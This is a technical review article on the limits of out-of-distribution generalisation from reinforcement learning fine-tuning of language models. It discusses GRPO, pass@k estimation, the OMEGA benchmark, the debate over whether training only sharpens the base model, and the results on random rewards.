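# Out-of-distribution generalisation limits of reinforcement learning fine-tuning for language models

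## How reinforcement learning changes a language model, and what counts as out of distribution

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers used it to make OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length about mathematics and code before they answer. Few people doubt that it raises scores on problems like those in its training set, but researchers disagree about how far the gains extend to harder problems, other subjects, and methods that training never rewarded. They disagree partly over the evidence and partly because they measure how far the gains extend from different starting points.

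Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network with random initial weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text well but has no particular habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A model fresh from pretraining may continue with questions about the capital of Germany and then of Italy, since one quiz question often follows another.

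Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes most of that. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. For Tülu 3, which has a fully open recipe, they used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers and each whole answer gets a score, whereas SFT corrects each token of a supplied answer. Two kinds of score are common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a separate network that developers fit to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check that gives 1 if the final number matches the known result or the code passes its unit tests, and 0 if not. Tülu 3's RLVR stage used about 10,000 prompts, a hundredth of the number of examples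 in its SFT stage.

Actual training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. For R1, DeepSeek started with SFT on reasoning samples from an earlier reinforcement learning run, then ran RLVR at large scale. It then did SFT again on about 800,000 examples, mostly filtered outputs of the model it had just trained, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. So the term "base model", which in this literature means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, can refer to models with quite different training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used base models for mathematics that had only been pretrained, while its base models for code had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation (training on the answers of a stronger model). A gain over a model that has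 only been pretrained may include things that SFT would have taught anyway, such as putting the answer in the place the checker reads.

### One step of GRPO

Many of the experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A rollout is a complete answer, including its reasoning, that the policy generates during training.

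A step starts with one prompt and a group of rollouts for it (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). A checker or reward model gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage of that rollout. The optimiser makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved a set proportion from its old value in the rewarded direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective. With one reward per answer, all tokens in a rollout share the same advantage. If an answer turns out right despite a mistake along the way, the update reinforces the mistake as much as the correct steps around it.

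A group of four shows what the arithmetic does.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When all four rewards are the same, each equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its description of the algorithm. The advantage is therefore zero whether the four answers were all right or all wrong, and Lambert explains that a zero advantage means no update.

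The model therefore learns from a prompt only while it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is about 47% when p is one in a hundred and about 0.6% when p is one in ten thousand. Nearly all the computation on the harder prompts is wasted. The model may still learn to solve them, because training on other prompts changes the same weights and may raise p.

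Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. In the table, the lone correct answer in the first row has an advantage of 1.73, while each of the two correct answers in the second has 1. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because dividing favours prompts on which nearly all answers agree. He cautions that this also reduces the weight of prompts where only one or two attempts succeed, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

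The step above serves a larger objective, which in its usual form reads:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, which is the model being trained, and r(x, y) is the reward. The first term is the expected reward. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as π shifts towards answers that were improbable under π₀. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀, which limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

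The penalty grows slowly, though. If a model ends up always giving one correct answer to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1000, about 6.9. With β at 0.04, the penalty is then 0.28, against a reward of 1. For a one-in-a-million answer it is 0.55. (*DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 but averaged the penalty over tokens, so these figures only illustrate the scale.) At settings like this, the larger obstacle to a model taking up a rare method is that the method has to appear in a rollout first. Developers introduced the penalty mainly because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a language model that drifts far enough will find the reward model's errors. With a verifiable reward that worry is smaller, and Yue and colleagues describe the term as optional.

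### New to which training data?

A language model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning has been trained on two very different distributions. The pretraining text is enormous and covers nearly every subject people write about, while the reinforcement learning prompts may be only a few thousand problems of one type. "Out of distribution" (OOD) means that a test problem differs in some way from a training set, so the term is vague unless the writer specifies which set.

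*DeepSeekMath* shows that questions left out of reinforcement learning can still be familiar to a model from earlier training. Its reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two collections of school and competition problems, so the paper treats those two benchmarks as in-domain and every other benchmark, including several in Chinese, as out-of-domain. Those labels fit the reinforcement learning prompts, but the researchers had drawn the prompts from a larger SFT set and deliberately left out the rest, to see how reinforcement learning would affect benchmarks with no data in that phase. The model had already trained on the omitted questions during SFT, and had read a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. The reverse case is just as easy to construct. A programmer can invent a puzzle today, generate a thousand instances and use them for reinforcement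 learning, which makes the puzzle familiar to the model although no pretraining text contains it.

If a test is new only relative to the reinforcement learning prompts, a good score could mean that training taught the model something general, or that it brought out something the model had already learned from text. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes the same point about failures. A drop in performance may reflect how far the test data are from the pretraining and fine-tuning data combined, so it may be poor evidence about the shift the experimenter had in mind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

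The standard test, which *LUNA* (2023) sets out before explaining why it fits language models badly, counts an input x as in distribution if its probability under the training data, P(x), is at least some threshold λ, and as out of distribution if it is lower. Applying the test requires knowing P, but many developers do not publish their pretraining data, and the published collections are too large for anyone to read. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives this difficulty in establishing what the training data left out as the main reason why so little research exists on detecting out-of-distribution inputs to such models. Searching the data for a test item's exact wording would not be enough, because a paraphrase, a translation or a worked solution to a similar problem could have prepared the model just as well. Researchers often fall back on test material that appeared after the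 model's training data end. This rules out verbatim copies, until the model is replaced by one with a later cut-off, but the new material may still resemble the training data, as when this year's exam reuses many of last year's problem types.

Another complaint is that "outside the training distribution" is undefined until one says what larger set that distribution belongs to. The phrase can mean the same sum with longer numbers, or a science that nobody has founded yet. Someone learning an unfamiliar board game has never seen its rules but has often seen dice, turns, pieces and scoring, so one could defend calling the game either in or out of distribution. A phrase this loose easily becomes a name for whatever models currently get wrong, and the claim that models fail out of distribution can then never turn out false. The complaint is fair, and the remedy, though tedious, is to specify the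 training set and how the test differs from it. For language models, that difference need not be in the subject matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution too, so a familiar problem under an unfamiliar marking scheme is also a shift.

Synthetic tasks make such statements possible. The strictest design is to train a model from scratch on data whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes. A model trained only on this text, character by character, has had essentially no exposure to typos. The paper then adds one typo to each of a chosen percentage of the words, which controls the size of the shift. The drawback is that the resulting model is only a toy model. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution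 Generalization* calls training from scratch a pure and accurate protocol, but a heavy burden for large models.

Most work on reinforcement learning starts with an existing pretrained model and uses a program to generate both the reinforcement learning prompts and the test problems. Researchers then know exactly how the test problems differ from those prompts, but they can only infer what the model learned in pretraining.

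### Counting successes with pass@k

One tool for that inference is the base model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nobody knows p exactly, and the obvious shortcut of putting the observed success rate into that formula gives a consistent underestimate, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The reason is the shape of the curve. As a function of p it bends downwards, so chance errors that make the observed rate too low cost more than equal errors in the other direction gain. The remedy in that paper, now standard, is to draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

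pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct answer. Averaged over repeated experiments, the formula gives the true value. *CodeGen* (2022), to take one case, used 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct. Eight of the 10 possible selections fail when k = 1, so pass@1 = 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. When k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 = 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The shortcut would have given 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

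Researchers average these values over a set of problems, and the average can rank two models differently at different k. For example, one model might solve half of the problems on every attempt and never solve the others, while a second has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model's pass@k is 0.50 at every k. The second has a pass@1 of 0.10 and a pass@100 above 0.999. The first model is better when each problem gets only one attempt, but the second can solve twice as many problems with enough attempts.

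Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to measure what they call the reasoning boundary, the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated large number of samples. They point out that with an astronomically large k, even randomly chosen tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so k has to be stated, and the boundary is meaningful only at values that a laboratory can feasibly run, such as 128 or 1,024. Researchers disagree about how much a success at large k shows about a model's ability, partly because a faulty argument can end in the right answer.

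### Three directions in which a problem can be new

Test prompts can differ from training prompts in kind as well as in degree. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what an established style of thinking allows, and transforming that style so that previously unthinkable ideas become thinkable. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics benchmark based on this account, with training and test problems for each kind.

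Exploratory generalisation means applying a trained method to harder instances of the same kind of problem. In OMEGA's example, the training problem is to count the rectangles whose sides all lie on sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. The test problem replaces the octagon with a regular dodecagon (twelve sides), which requires more of the same reasoning.

Compositional generalisation means solving a problem that requires combining skills trained separately. In one example, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers, such as 21385 and 2961, and separately on finding the roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The first factorises as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second as (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Sun and colleagues wanted test problems that require integrating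 two skills rather than applying one after the other.

To test transformative generalisation, a problem must make the trained method fail or become impractically long, so that a different method is needed. The training problem is to count the distinct five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. The trained method splits the count by how often c appears. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, which makes 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when n − 1 copies of each of three letters are available. The number of cases now grows with n. It is much quicker to start from the 3ⁿ words possible without a limit and subtract the three that the limit excludes, which repeat one letter n times. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

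The examples come from 40 problem templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. A program fills in each template and computes the answer, so no human marking is needed. Each template has its own measure of complexity, such as the number of letters or the size of a matrix. Sun and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 training problems for each setting, and repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the exploratory settings, the training problems came from the two lowest levels of complexity and the out-of-distribution tests from higher levels. The compositional and transformative parts of the benchmark have seven categories each. The templates are kept apart because, after training on a large mixed collection of mathematics problems, nobody can tell which of them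 produced a gain.

Two features of the design limit what the labels can mean. The first is that a label depends on the training set. The dodecagon problem appears twice in the paper, once as the exploratory test described above and once as a compositional test, after training on rotated polygons and on patterns in strings of letters. This is consistent, because whether a problem is a harder version of something or a combination of things depends on what came before it in training. The second, more serious limit is that a method missing from the fine-tuning problems may still appear in the pretraining text. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard trick in combinatorics, and Qwen2.5's pretraining text very probably contains many examples of it. A transformative test in OMEGA is therefore new relative to a thousand training problems, and success on it would not by itself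 show that a model had invented a method. Results for models of 7 billion parameters also do not necessarily carry over to the frontier systems of 2026, which have had far more reinforcement learning on far more varied tasks.

Researchers have reached three views from experiments like these. The first is that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making it more reliable at producing answers it could already reach. The second is that, with suitable tasks and enough training, it can teach procedures that the base model does not produce in any feasible number of samples. The third is that it combines and extends skills from earlier training rather than creating new ones, and so reaches solutions that the base model misses.

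## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model

The sharpening view holds that a trained model relies on solutions its base model could already write. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for it. They gave models from before and after RLVR up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved many more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts.

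### Many attempts favour the base model

For mathematics, the base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had only been pretrained. They were compared with public versions that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The test problems came from six benchmarks, ranging from the school arithmetic of GSM8K to AIME 2024, thirty problems from an American competition for strong school students. For code, the starting models were an instruction-tuned 7B model and a distilled 14B model, and for problems with images, the starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampling settings.

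In all three areas the pass@k curves crossed, usually when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with especially strong AIME results, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models still overtook them as k grew.

To see how this can happen, suppose a test has only two problems, A and B. On each attempt, the base model solves A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.05. After training, it solves A with probability 0.95 and never solves B.

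| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

Given many attempts, the base model would also solve A, so the trained model gains no advantage from its improvement on A and loses half the test by failing B. A crossing does not prove that the trained model can never solve B, though. If its probability of solving B had fallen to 0.001 instead of 0, its pass@100 would be about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 it gets from A alone, yet it would solve B more than 99% of the time given 5,000 attempts.

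Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved, because a trained model could lose some problems and gain others without the change showing in its average score. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a range of programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model had missed.

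GRPO might have caused the earlier result, so the group also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. Every run used 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and no KL penalty. The group tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and, as an out-of-domain check, on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
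|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Range over six algorithms | 23.8–28.1 | 67.0–69.7 | 73.5–75.6 | 96.4–97.4 |
| GRPO after 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

All six algorithms more than doubled accuracy on a single attempt but barely changed pass@256. On MATH500, all six finished with pass@256 above the base model's, by one to six problems out of 500. These runs fit the claim that training makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve, but they show little sign that training narrows that range. There is some sign of narrowing in the longer GRPO run, where pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test fell from 68.3 at step 150 to 63.9 at step 450.

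Yue and colleagues then used perplexity to measure how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.3 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/1.3, or 77%. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from the 7B base model and 16 from the trained model, and measured the perplexity of all of them under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the low part of the range for the base model's own answers, which suggests that the trained model's answers resembled what the base model tends to write.

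Two problems are weak evidence that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model. Perplexity is also an average per token, so a 1,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.3 has a total probability of only about 10⁻¹¹⁴. Low perplexity shows that an answer is typical in style and step-by-step wording, but not how often the base model would find the method.

The hand check of reasoning is better evidence. If base models reached rare correct answers by luck, their lead at large k would mean little. For GSM8K, the researchers read every correct answer to problems that a model solved in more than 0% but less than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing any reasoning,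 which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model had one to four of six.

Distillation, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k. The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. A 7B model can therefore learn more than its pretraining gave it, and Yue and colleagues conclude that new reasoning patterns have to come from a stronger teacher. But R1 was itself a product of large-scale RLVR, so the same question applies to it. Reinforcement learning may have given R1 those patterns, or only brought them out of its own, much larger base model.

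### How far reward can raise a rare answer

A short derivation gives the view a theoretical basis. For a single prompt, the objective with the KL penalty is E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the reference model. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) turns the objective into

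β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer whose original probability is zero stays at zero however large its reward.

If the reward is 1 or 0 and the reference model answers correctly with total probability c, the optimal policy answers correctly with probability

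c · exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c · exp(1/β))

With β at 0.25, exp(1/β) is about 54.6. If no other answer is correct, a correct answer with a probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.36. One with a probability of 0.000001 rises to about 0.00005, which is still too rare to see in practice.

The derivation assumes that the optimiser reaches the optimum, which requires the model to sample the correct answer during training. If each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 0.16% of the time. The GRPO run above used 450 steps of 128 prompts each, with 2,000 prompts in the training set, so each prompt came up about 29 times. With 8 rollouts each time, that makes about 230 attempts per prompt, and the chance of even one success is about 2%. Yue and colleagues think language models differ in this respect from the game-playing systems that discovered new strategies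 from scratch. In their view, the space of possible texts is so large that the model can find rewards only by relying on habits from pretraining, and those habits also keep the search close to what it would have written anyway.

As a proof of a ceiling, the derivation is weak. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero, so every finite text has some chance. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, make this point although their title and most of their evidence favour the sharpening view. Their own version of the derivation restricts the trained model to answers that the base model can give, but as a premise. (Exact zeros do occur when developers cut off the least likely tokens at sampling time, as both groups did in their tests.)

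The possible gain also depends heavily on β. The odds of a correct answer can grow by a factor of 55 when β is 0.25 and by a factor of about 70 billion when it is 0.04, which would make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain. The six-algorithm comparison had no penalty, so the formula sets no limit on how much the odds of any answer with a non-zero probability can grow.

The reference model can also change during training. ProRL, which trained a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models for unusually long, periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. If each round reached its optimum at β = 0.25, the probability of a one-in-a-million answer would rise to about 0.003 after two rounds, 0.14 after three and 0.90 after four. The remaining obstacle is the amount of sampling needed, and a laboratory that can run more rollouts per prompt can find rarer successes. Training on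 easier problems can also help with harder ones, and some researchers have used this to train models on problems where they had initially observed no successes.

The formula also conflicts with the data. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k never falls at any k. The crossing curves therefore cannot be a consequence of this objective. If trained models really do lose the ability to solve some problems, the cause must be how the optimiser reaches its solution. An ablation by Yue and colleagues is consistent with this. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which should hold the model closer to its broad starting distribution, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

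### Problems that training loses

Wu and colleagues counted the losses question by question, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts at each. The base models in the table had already been through distillation or other fine-tuning. The questions cover mathematics, science, code, logic and factual recall, except in the OLMo-2 row, which covers only mathematics and uses 256 attempts per question.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
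|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every row shows more losses than gains. If training had changed nothing, sampling luck would produce roughly equal numbers of each, so 175 losses against 48 gains is a real decline, while 23 against 16 could easily be chance. The small number of gains is harder to interpret, because a base model that already solves most of a benchmark leaves little room for improvement. The base model for ProRL had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions, and the trained model solved 9 of the remaining 136.

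Some of the individual puzzles are more informative than the totals. The clearest example of sharpening is a hard graph-colouring task, where the base model was right 12% of the time on one attempt and ProRL 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. A third task, colouring graphs with 20 vertices, is harder to classify. On one attempt, the base model's measured score was 0.0% and ProRL's was 88.1%, but the base model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts. One can call this sharpening, because the base model could already produce solutions, or a new ability, because someone using the base model normally would be very unlikely to see one.

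Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, offer an explanation of the losses. An update made for one problem x with answer y also changes the probability of an answer y′ to another problem x′. For a small learning rate η, the change is approximately

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · K · A(x, y)

Here A is the advantage of the answer that the model trained on, and K is the dot product of the two gradients, the directions in weight space that would make each answer more likely. If the gradients point in opposing directions, rewarding y makes y′ less likely. Penalising a wrong answer can also make a correct answer to another problem less likely if the two answers are similar. Nguyen and colleagues call this effect negative interference. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and tracked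 correct solutions that the base model had written to problems outside the current batch. The average effect of an update on these solutions became more negative as training went on. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference also correlated with larger falls in pass@128, though the two may have a common cause.

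Rare solutions suffer most because the model trains on its own samples; interference alone would not determine which problems get worse. Over many samples, the push an answer receives is proportional to its probability times its advantage. If two correct answers to a problem have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.06, the common one receives about ten times the push, even though both earn the same reward. Similarly, most successes come from problems the base model usually solves, and the other problems are changed mainly by the side effects of training on those. Nguyen and colleagues call this outcome winner-take-all. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how it reinforces itself. Valid alternatives that become rare stop appearing in the samples, which removes the signal that could have made them more likely again.

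With GRPO, pass@1 rose in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but performance at the largest number of attempts fell in ten of them. On Minerva, for example, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 11.6 to 29.4, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9 to 60.7. The largest drop was Llama's on AIME 2025, from 48.2 to 25.3. The two exceptions were the 7B model on AIME 2024, which rose from 81.8 to 84.8, and Llama on Minerva, which gained about 1.5 points.

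The group could also see what the model had lost on Minerva. Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems either by writing a program or by reasoning in words. On the training problems, reasoning in words was more often right at the start, and GRPO steadily moved the model towards it. The model carried this preference over to Minerva and gave up programs there too, although programs had been more accurate on Minerva and training included no Minerva problems.

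The same researchers avoided much of the damage with a different recipe. They trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and replaced the usual KL penalty with a penalty for forgetting the base model's answers. On Minerva, this gave the 7B model a pass@256 of 71.7, higher than both GRPO and the base model, and a pass@1 of 30.4. The narrowing therefore comes at least partly from common training recipes, not from learning from rewards itself. Wu and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DAPO suggests that imitation narrows the model less. With the same base model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and data, SFT kept or increased the number of problems solved in 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

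### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, a reward that carries very little information might be enough. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested the extreme case of rewards unrelated to correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checks, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the effect largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

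*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. The instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model also hardly improved. Part of the reason may be that the standard chat format sharply reduced the base model's accuracy, so its starting score was probably too low and some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

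Random rewards should not teach a model anything on average, because each answer is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. Researchers disagree about why scores rose anyway. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to the algorithm's clipping step, which they argue favours answers that were already likely and so strengthened Qwen's tendency to reason in code. (Nguyen and colleagues found that correct rewards moved the same model family away from code, so training seems able to shift these models in either direction between two existing tendencies.) Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable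 gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination is the full explanation. It notes that its training datasets do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not answer the reconstruction result, which concerns the test problems. It attributes the effect of clipping under random rewards mainly to changes in entropy, the spread of the model's output probabilities. However, *Checking the Checkers* describes work in which models outside the Qwen family also gained from random rewards, and in which the bias from clipping was too small to matter. The studies differ in prompts, clipping and models, and the review leaves the question open.

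*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) later examined the dependence on the starting point more precisely. It trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, when the prompt contained no problem, gave a sharply different result from the random tokens alone. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints also changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with random rewards.

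For the models that improve, these results strongly support the sharpening view, since a random reward carries no information about how to solve a problem. They also weaken studies that rely on Qwen's MATH-500 scores to claim that a reward taught the model something. They do not show that correct rewards work the same way. Correct rewards added another 7.7 points on MATH-500 and accounted for nearly all of the gain on newer problems. The extent to which pretraining data determines the outcome is central to the view that reinforcement learning combines and extends earlier skills.

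### Whether a rare success counts

The argument from crossing curves depends on pass@k, which counts a correct final answer regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but base models give more varied final answers than trained ones. Wu and colleagues measured this variety over 32 attempts per problem and found that it was lower for the trained model in every comparison. The entropy of the final answers was 1.61 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.61 for its trained version, DAPO-32B. A model that gives fewer different answers has fewer chances to be right by accident, so a trained model could fall behind its base model at large k without having lost any ability to reason.

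Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the written-out reasoning, or "chain of thought", is also correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each solution several times, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. With ordinary pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, caught up with the trained model, DAPO-32B, as in the earlier work. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ends. On MATH-500 and AMC23 the difference was small, and on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point deficit, the trained model showed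 no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that DAPO's training problems, all mathematics with whole-number answers, were too unlike Minerva's.

They also prove a theorem about why rewarding final answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, a the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantage of rollouts with correct reasoning is (1 − p)(a − b)/σ, which is positive whenever a is greater than b. With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this is about +0.97, compared with −0.24 for rollouts with flawed reasoning. The theorem gives good reason to expect sounder solutions after training, but it doesn't count against the sharpening view, because it describes how correct reasoning becomes more common once some rollouts contain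 it. If p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce.

The experiment is the more serious challenge, but its result depends on the judge, whose standard was reasoning that is both accurate and complete. Wu and colleagues found that answers on AIME 2024 averaged about 1,250 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and about 6,900 for DAPO-32B, so a strict judge might reject some base-model solutions that were sound but brief. Running the judge several times reduces random errors but would not remove such a bias.

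Yue and colleagues, by contrast, checked solutions by hand and found sound ones from the base model for nearly all of its rarely solved problems. However, those checks were small, and human readers can also miss errors. One of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up a valid final equation, but it then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. Whether such a solution should count depends on whether the measure is meant to capture the method or the whole argument.

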